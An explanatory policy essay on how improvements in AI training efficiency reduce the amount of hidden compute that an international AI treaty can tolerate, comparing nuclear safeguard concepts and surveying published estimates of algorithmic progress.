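# How gains in algorithmic efficiency shrink the significant quantity of AI compute during a treaty

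## What is a significant quantity of AI compute, and why would it shrink?

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI depend on counting those chips. One of the fullest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require states to declare their AI chips, gather them in facilities open to inspectors and ban training runs above a set size. Any such count will probably be incomplete, because smuggled chips leave few records and a government may hide some chips on purpose. The parties therefore have to decide how much missing computing capacity, or compute, they can tolerate. The *significant quantity* is the smallest amount of unaccounted compute that would let its holder do what the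 agreement exists to prevent. Better training methods lower it, because a developer who has them can reach the same capability with less computation.

### The nuclear yardstick

The term "significant quantity" comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as roughly the amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would normally have to enrich the material further before building a weapon.

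These are planning figures, not critical masses, and they allow for material lost in conversion and manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common reading of them as the minimum needed for a bomb. He points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Whether the IAEA should lower its own figures is a long-running dispute. In practice, the significant quantity determines how often inspectors must visit to ensure that nobody can divert that much material between visits. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often.

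The significant quantity is also used to judge *material unaccounted for*, the gap between a plant's book inventory and what a physical stocktake finds. Accountants calculate this gap by adding receipts to the opening stock, then subtracting shipments and the closing stock. If a plant handles countable items, the gap should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Some gap is expected at a plant that handles powders and solutions, because every measurement has some error, so the size of the gap matters. Missing 200 grams of plutonium is a nuisance, while 20 kg is more than two significant quantities.

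Measurement error can be far larger than a significant quantity. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect at Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant. Miller assumed a measurement uncertainty of 1%. The IAEA's standard at the time was a 95% chance of detecting a loss with a 5% rate of false alarms, which requires the loss to be at least 3.29 times the uncertainty. On a flow of roughly 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, that comes to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. For a time, the IAEA adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect rather than on what a bomb requires.

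### Missing chips

AI chips are countable items. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips, inspectors should find 10,000. Undeclared chips are the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, do not give off radiation that a detector at a border can pick up. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a public estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Most of the rest belong to Chinese firms or smaller buyers, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Governments with access to sales records and intelligence could presumably trace more.

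The *inventory error* is the amount of compute that could exist without appearing in the chip count, given the best available accounting. The *tolerance* is the amount of unaccounted compute that the agreement accepts without treating it as a sign of violation. A workable agreement needs a tolerance above the inventory error and below the significant quantity. If the tolerance is too low, honest states will routinely be suspected of violations, and if it is too high, a state can carry out the prohibited activity while its accounts look acceptable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that, after a census of existing chips, the inventory error for data-centre compute could probably come down to a level comparable with marginal sources such as consumer chips.

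A declared chip can run undeclared work, so inspectors would need compute accounting as well as a way to find chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as checking that declared jobs account for a high fraction of the compute used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say a data centre would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

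### From operations to chips

Chip-hours matter because a chip can be used repeatedly, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. The number of chips determines how fast their holder can compute, but what the holder can achieve also depends on how long the chips run.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. They measure a stock of chips in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The conversion between the two is

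chips = FLOP / (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real training run achieves, given that chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 chips. Over a full year it takes about 80. At the same speed, the number of H100s for other sizes and durations is:

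| Size of training run | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about 3 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 80 | 16 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 1,600 |

The results depend on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit, and 50% utilisation, a combination they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip is then about 2.5 times as fast as in the table, so 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years, rather than the table's five. Their draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored, and they consider two years long enough to make the prohibited run "somewhat impractical" on a cluster of that size.

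That judgement looks weaker for an agreement that may have to last decades. The IAEA uses the term *protracted diversion* for the nuclear version of the problem, in which a state removes small amounts of material that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. An evader only has to divert chips once, because a cluster of 80 H100s hidden on the first day can complete 10^24 FLOP every year. So it makes little sense to state a significant quantity in chips without also stating a length of time.

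### A basic model of the decline

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, as set by methods, data and training recipes. When it doubles, a developer needs half the FLOP for the same capability, and so half the chips for a run of the same length. The simplest model of this over time is

Q(t) = Q0 / g^t

Here Q0 is the significant quantity, in H100e, on the day the agreement takes effect, and Q(t) is the significant quantity t years later. The *efficiency rate*, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Scher and colleagues take g to be 3, while Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. If g is 3, a requirement of 320 H100e falls to 107 after one year, 36 after two, 12 after three and little more than 1 after five. Efficiency gains don't make the chip count more accurate, so a tolerance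 that was safe at the start can end up above the significant quantity even if nobody hides another chip.

Under this model, a fixed limit on training also goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP as a level they did not expect to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025. It was below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. If g has been 3 since then, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 matches one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with August 2025 methods, more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

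Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggested in a footnote that the parties should ideally update a compute threshold as efficiency advances. An update addresses only one of the two problems that Barnett describes. If dangerous models become trainable below the legal limit, the parties can lower the limit for the data centres they monitor. But dangerous training will also begin to fit on clusters that nobody monitors, and lowering the limit does not help to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking at what facility size each part of an enforcement system stops working, which they call its *enforcement breaking point*. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones remain feasible as the compute needed for dangerous training shrinks, though monitoring gets more expensive. The search for hidden facilities fails first,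 because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

The formula is crude because it treats progress as smooth, although discoveries come in lumps, and assumes that a secret project gets every improvement immediately and in full. It is still good enough to show how a patient evader should behave. Suppose that a run has to keep the methods it started with. A project with few chips can then start now or wait for a more efficient method. If the run would take D years when started today, a project that waits s years finishes after s + D/g^s years. It finishes earliest if it waits until the run would take 1/ln(g) years, which is about 11 months at g = 3. A project whose sixteen H100s would need five years if it started today should therefore wait about a year and a half. The run would then take 11 months, and the project would finish about two and a half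 years from today.

If g is only 1.1, as it might be under an effective ban on research, the project gains almost nothing by waiting and should start its five-year run at once. Slow accumulation on a small cluster is therefore a bigger part of the problem when an agreement has nearly halted algorithmic progress than when progress is fast.

### Why better chips are a separate matter

Chips improve too, and an estimate can easily count the same gain twice. Measuring compute in H100e prevents most of this. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. When a faster chip appears, a secret project needs fewer physical chips but the same number of H100e. Dollars would be a worse unit because they mix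 hardware improvements with algorithmic progress. CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists both as causes of the rapid fall in the cost of matching an older model.

Counting compute in H100e doesn't account for energy efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. At that rate, it would rise by a factor of 4.3 over five years. A hidden site with the same capacity in H100e would then draw less than a quarter of the power, making it harder to spot. This wouldn't change the significant quantity, but it may increase the inventory error.

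Number formats cause a smaller complication. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed and the draft by Scher and colleagues by their 16-bit speed, so the same chip can have two ratings. A developer who learns to train in 8-bit arithmetic also gets up to twice the work out of an H100, even though the inventory still counts it as one H100. One can enter that gain in the conversion formula, as more operations per second, or in g, as a better method, but entering it in both would make the significant quantity fall too fast.

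### What the starting quantity depends on

The figure of 10^24 FLOP used so far as the dangerous amount is a cautious guess. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The right value of Q0 also depends on which activity the parties fear.

Q0 is large if the fear is that a covert project will repeat a frontier training run, which Barnett estimates would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A project that starts from an existing model needs far less compute, so the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. At the speed used above, 32 H100s would reach that limit in 90 days. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights (the numbers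 that make up a trained model) of many of them.

Secret research is harder to quantify. It may consist of many modest experiments over several years with no single large run, in which case total chip-hours matter more than the size of any cluster. It produces better methods, so it also raises g for whoever gets the results.

Misuse of a finished model has the smallest significant quantity because, according to Barnett, a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Scher and colleagues expect that searches may become quite difficult for clusters below about 100 chips. If a model that is dangerous to run has already leaked when an agreement begins, the significant quantity is below the inventory error from the first day, regardless of later algorithmic progress.

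All of these definitions are absolute. They are based on what a given amount of compute can do, which grows with efficiency, so the significant quantity shrinks. A relative definition would instead set it as a share of the compute behind the most advanced lawful project, say 1%. That suits a different worry, that a hidden project will overtake the lawful ones or that attackers will get better AI than defenders. If both sides use the same methods, an efficiency gain helps them equally and the share can stay at 1%. Measured in H100e, the significant quantity may even rise, because compute at the frontier grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

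Scher and colleagues take the absolute view. They answer the objection that new chips will soon dwarf the existing stock by arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share of the total. That seems right for an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a system that could destroy humanity, since a larger lawful stock of chips does not make such a system harmless. A relative definition would also do little to keep the significant quantity from shrinking under their draft agreement. The draft limits monitored training runs to an approved list of methods, which would hold the lawful frontier roughly still. A covert project that kept finding better methods would gain on that frontier every year and need a smaller and smaller share of compute to catch up.

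## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability fallen?

Published estimates of the efficiency rate, g, run from about 3 to about 60. A requirement of 320 H100e would fall to 16 H100e, the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters, in about two years and nine months at g = 3 and nine months at g = 60. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could become self-accelerating. Existing estimates of g differed by a factor of ten, more than those of any other input to the model.

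Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI models is due to growth in compute and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Anything the researchers leave out or measure badly ends up in the remainder. For each model they need a release date, the training compute (which companies often keep secret), and a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. Such measures are scarce because models soon get close to full marks on any test.

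Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result would have been different with another target. Better methods seem to matter little when the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. They seem to explain almost everything when the target is so hard that early models may not reach it with any realistic amount of compute.

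### Fitting a formula to published models

The figure of 3 goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), which measures capability by *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The dataset covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text.

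A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from. Theirs was, in simplified form,

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants they fitted to the data. To represent progress, they assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N by one fixed factor and D by another. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so g is the product of the two factors.

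On this model, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That makes g about 2.7 (range 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3. This interval leaves out uncertainty about the formula itself. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. When they pooled the ten that predicted best, the central estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which puts g anywhere from 1.6 to 256.

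Compute budgets grew over the same years as methods improved, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Progress was also less steady than the smooth rate suggests. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself, as much as nearly two years of average progress.

Policymakers have mostly heard the 2024 figure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the fall at 3 times a year and say that studies cannot rule out rates from 2 to 6. They also say that at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That range looks too low, because a fall of 6 times a year compounds to about 1,300 times over four years, and even 3 times a year gives 81.

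### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to what a model can do for someone with harmful aims. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as programming or mathematics, are a better guide, but most are useful for only a year or two before models score near the maximum. To compare models over a longer period, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best reproduce the scores. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

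They then related capability to compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share methods and data and differ mainly in size. Only three such families had enough data for the estimate, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

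A model can be among the most capable because its developer spent a lot on compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the models with the highest b at each date, which are the best algorithmically regardless of size. They found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 9 a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. This figure is probably more useful for an inspectorate, since a covert project short of chips would copy the most efficient methods it could find.

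Both results depend heavily on k, and the same scores give rates from 3.5 to 30 times a year depending on the method. Among the algorithmically best models, the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year if k comes from Llama 2 alone and by a factor of 30 if it comes from Llama 3.1. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to drop it. Estimating k from every model with known compute lowers the rate to 3.5. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k includes some of the progress from better methods. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20.

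### Following the cheapest model at each level

A more direct approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute developers need to reach it over time. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first author of the draft agreement, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For capability levels spaced five points apart, Scher picked out the models that reached each level with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it, then fitted a line to their compute over time.

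The slopes for 12 capability levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16. The average, weighted by Scher's confidence in each level, was 57, which the title rounds to 60.

That average depends heavily on the 45-point level, where the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Without that level, the same weights give an average of about 25. The 45-point line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody made tenfold algorithmic progress in that week, although the slope at this level stays very steep even without Grok 3.

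Most of the lines are also short. Those at 30 points and above each cover less than nine months, and the highest cover only a few weeks. The three lines that span more than two years, at 5, 15 and 20 points, fall by factors of 16, 11 and 9 a year. The 20-point line is the most reliable because it starts with GPT-4, probably the first model to score that high, and passes through eight models in 28 months. The lines for lower scores also start with GPT-4, but only because the data lack older, weaker models, which makes those lines too steep.

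A critic in the online discussion of Scher's post first blamed the result on a few wasteful models. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the figures were too high but agreed that 3 was too low for this purpose, and the critic's forecast for the following year implies a fall of about 13 times. After weighing other studies, Scher expected a figure of 20, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

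Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same method as a check on their own. Their median estimate was a 10-fold fall in required compute per year, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they considered it unreliable. The compute needed fell 300-fold a year among models with a capability between 1.3 and 1.6 on their scale, but 10-fold a year among those between 1.4 and 1.7. GPT-5 matched Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that one-month gain over a year would give a 244-million-fold fall.

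### What the range of 3 to 60 covers

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the benchmark study, reviewed all this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate is meant to cover all training compute, including the stages after pretraining. Ho writes that it might change from day to day.

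The low end of Barnett's range of 3 to 60 comes from the 2024 study and the high end from Scher, with Anson Ho's 10 in between. These are central estimates, so the real uncertainty is wider. Scher also considered the result of 60 too high as an overall guess. The table shows how long it would take for a requirement of 320 H100e to fall to 16 under each estimate.

| Estimate | g | Range | Months from 320 to 16 H100e |
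|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pretraining loss | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) | 36 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 (across Llama families) | 20 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, algorithmically best models | 9 | 3 to 40 (across Llama families) | 16 |
| Anson Ho, overall judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | 16 |
| Scher, median of levels | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (across levels) | 13 |
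| Scher, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) | 12 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | not given | 9 |

Anson Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all find that the compute needed falls several-fold a year. Their agreement is a fair argument against a yearly factor near 1, which would mean almost no fall. It is weaker evidence for any particular value within the range, because the studies share people and data. Ho led two of them, and Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI, where Ho works. All of the studies also rely on models released before 2026.

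### One capability, two methods

Scher checked the fast estimate against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. The usual rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP for this training. Scher added 10% for later training, bringing the total to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and did better on the benchmarks.

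Direct observation shows that the compute needed for the older model's capability fell at least 11-fold in seven and a half months, a rate of about 47-fold a year.

The statistical method starts from the same 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and applies a general rate of decline. Over seven and a half months, the requirement falls to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the 2024 rate of 2.7 times a year, or to 2.8 × 10^24 at 6 times a year. Training the older model would take about 2,800 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. For the same capability seven and a half months later, an inspector would have expected a violator to need about 1,500 chips using the 2024 rate, or 900 using the rate of 6. Alibaba's actual run would have needed 250.

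Scher chose two models that were unusually efficient for their time, so the comparison favours the fast estimate. It still shows that a covert project with Alibaba's recipe could have far exceeded the average rate.

### Why the numbers differ

Part of the newer Qwen model's advantage comes from using more compute when it answers, because it is a reasoning model and writes out intermediate steps first. On the Artificial Analysis tests it produced about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that running all the tests cost $38 instead of $3.40. The newer model took less compute to train but uses more for *inference*, which means running the finished model. Studies that count only training compute therefore treat the whole drop in training compute as a saving.

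Whether this matters depends on what the violator wants. Scher considers inference cheap for someone planning serious harm, and cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that running costs do matter for economically useful work at the edge of what models can do. They would also matter to a covert project that plans to run thousands of AI researchers. Reasoning explains only part of the Qwen result, because the base versions of the two models perform about equally well, so the roughly elevenfold saving existed before any reasoning training.

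Benchmarks tend to give a higher rate than loss. Developers can tune a model to popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, both of which inflate newer models' scores. The index that Scher used also includes tests of AI models acting as agents, which few developers trained for in 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of tuning by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models did slightly better on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Loss understates progress because it misses most of what developers achieve after pretraining, when they teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason.

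That later work, called *post-training*, causes an accounting problem too. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Most compute figures leave out post-training, but benchmark scores reflect its benefits, so the uncounted compute looks like an efficiency gain. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in the data, though far more for Grok 4. Post-training can also produce large one-off gains. An Epoch AI analysis put the compute saving from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some mathematics and science tests. An analyst who measures across such a jump will get a high annual rate.

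Better data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms. The 2024 study could not separate their effects, and Anson Ho now suspects that data explain most of the gains. The distinction would not matter to a covert project that could get the data.

*Distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is more contentious. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Standard accounting counts the small model's compute and ignores the teacher's. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis to measure what compute achieves on its own. Scher included them, arguing that future developers will have existing models to learn from. A treaty violator with a leaked or published model would too. Including distilled models made little difference in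 the benchmark study, lowering the rate from 6 to 5. But companies often do not disclose distillation, so the "undistilled" group probably contained some distilled models.

Errors in the compute figures bias the direct method's result upwards. The method selects the model with the least compute, so one figure that is too low can determine the whole line, while one that is too high usually has no effect. In an early version of Scher's analysis, a couple of mistaken database entries produced a rate of about 200. Missing models can also distort the result. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, but it has no reliable compute estimate. Starting from o1 might have made the line at that level less steep.

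The statistical methods assume that everyone's algorithms are equally good at any given date. Anson Ho describes a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimates. Nearly all the methods also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes.

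Some widely quoted figures measure something other than the compute needed to train a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets the 2024 study beside a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of 3 times a year from a study of AI prices. The last figure is close to the others but concerns the cost of running a model. The price study found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 3 after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. That rate is relevant if the parties fear misuse of a finished model.

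### Which rate suits a treaty

Scher distinguishes two quantities that people call algorithmic progress. The *catch-up rate* is how fast the compute needed to repeat a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The *frontier rate* is how much more compute last year's methods would have needed to produce this year's best model. Nobody tests this directly, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models. The estimates of 2.7 and 6 are closest to a frontier rate, and Scher's 16 to 57 are catch-up rates. The figure of 9 lies between the two because it is based on the most efficient models but isn't tied to a capability that someone had already reached.

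Catching up is probably faster because the second developer knows that the goal is achievable and often knows roughly how the first one did it. The second developer can also generate training data with existing models and avoid the first developer's waste, which may be large if that developer was in a hurry and had chips to spare.

The catch-up rate therefore applies to a violator who wants to repeat a known capability. Suppose the parties want to stop anyone from reproducing a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, or about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. After two years, a violator would need about 360 chips at g = 3, but only 40 at g = 9 and 8 at g = 20. A tolerance based on the 2024 study would allow far too many chips.

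Projecting the highest catch-up rates over many years would be just as wrong. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 each year, that same model would need less than 5 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, which one H100 could perform in about a day and a half. None of the datasets contains a saving close to that size. Some of the early saving also comes from removing the first developer's waste, which can happen only once. The longest reliable line in Scher's data, which starts with GPT-4, falls by a factor of about 9 a year. For a known capability, a reasonable planning assumption is a factor of 10 to 20 a year for the first year or two and closer to 9 after that.

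A violator who seeks a capability that nobody has reached has no teacher model and no proof that the goal is possible. The frontier rate applies in this case, and the evidence supports a value from about 3 to 9. The superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent is such a capability. The slower decline offers only limited reassurance, because overestimating the starting quantity by a factor of ten is equivalent to more than two years of progress at g = 2.7.

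The applicable rate can change while an agreement is in force. Once anyone builds the dangerous system, whether in secret or in a country outside the agreement, the starting quantity is known and the faster catch-up rate applies. Each factor of ten in an agreement's margin lasts longer if the agreement is signed before that point than after it.

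## Do efficiency gains reach a small hidden cluster?

The formula Q(t) = Q0 / g^t uses the same efficiency rate for training runs of all sizes. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They found that two of the most important improvements of the past decade save little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how fast the significant quantity falls for someone with few chips.

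### Taking a modern model apart

The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team looked for the improvements that account for this figure. They ran an ablation experiment on a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

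No single component mattered much. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7. Changing the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range cut it by a factor of 1.9, and a newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.4. The improvements also overlapped. Four of them together cut compute by a factor of only 1.33, compared with 3.55 if their separate effects had multiplied.

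Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. Moving from an LSTM to the modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in runs of roughly 10^15 FLOP. The team then added published estimates for improvements it could not test, such as *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. The combined gain was still less than a factor of 100, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

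### Savings that grow with the run

To see whether size made the difference, the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Each design has its own constants A and α. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer improves more with extra compute. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each hundredfold increase in C therefore makes the transformer's compute advantage about six times larger.

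A transformer with the components of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so it falls behind much more slowly. The fitted constants give these figures:

| Modern transformer's training run | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Compute a 2017-style transformer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 15 times as much | 1.1 times as much |
| 10^18 FLOP | 90 times | 1.3 times |
| 10^20 FLOP | 540 times | 1.6 times |
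| 10^22 FLOP | 3,200 times | 2.0 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 19,000 times | 2.5 times |

The move to transformers is thus a *scale-dependent improvement*, a change in method whose saving grows with the size of the training run. The study identifies one more, the correction of a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. According to a widely used scaling law from 2020, developers should spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that they should increase the model and its training text at the same pace. By the formula that Gundlach's team derived, this correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

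At the compute budget that the study assigns to 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, all the improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The first version of the study, from November 2025, estimated 6,930. In the revised figure, transformers account for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the team's largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and its LSTM runs less than 10^17, yet the study projects the results to 10^23. The bottom row of the table goes even further. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, holding fixed the measured result at 10^16 FLOP, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, because few researchers have studied how to scale them. It is fairly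 safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, since the gap was already widening within the measured range, but the size of that advantage at 10^24 FLOP is much less certain.

If developers had switched to transformers in 2017 and then discovered nothing else, their advantage over LSTMs would still have grown as training runs grew, and a statistician would have recorded steady algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses the study's original figures to show that efficiency improved by a factor of 21,400 for runs that grew with the frontier until 2025, but only by a factor of 155 for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that smaller gain also came from the transformer.

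### Sorting advances by the compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if nobody could get more compute. They call an advance *compute-independent* if it gives similar benefits in small and large runs, and *compute-dependent* if the benefits appear mainly in large ones. Using published results, they estimate that transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts models by a factor of 7 to 11, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they studied were smaller. Layer normalisation, which stabilises training, and rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word order, each cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7.

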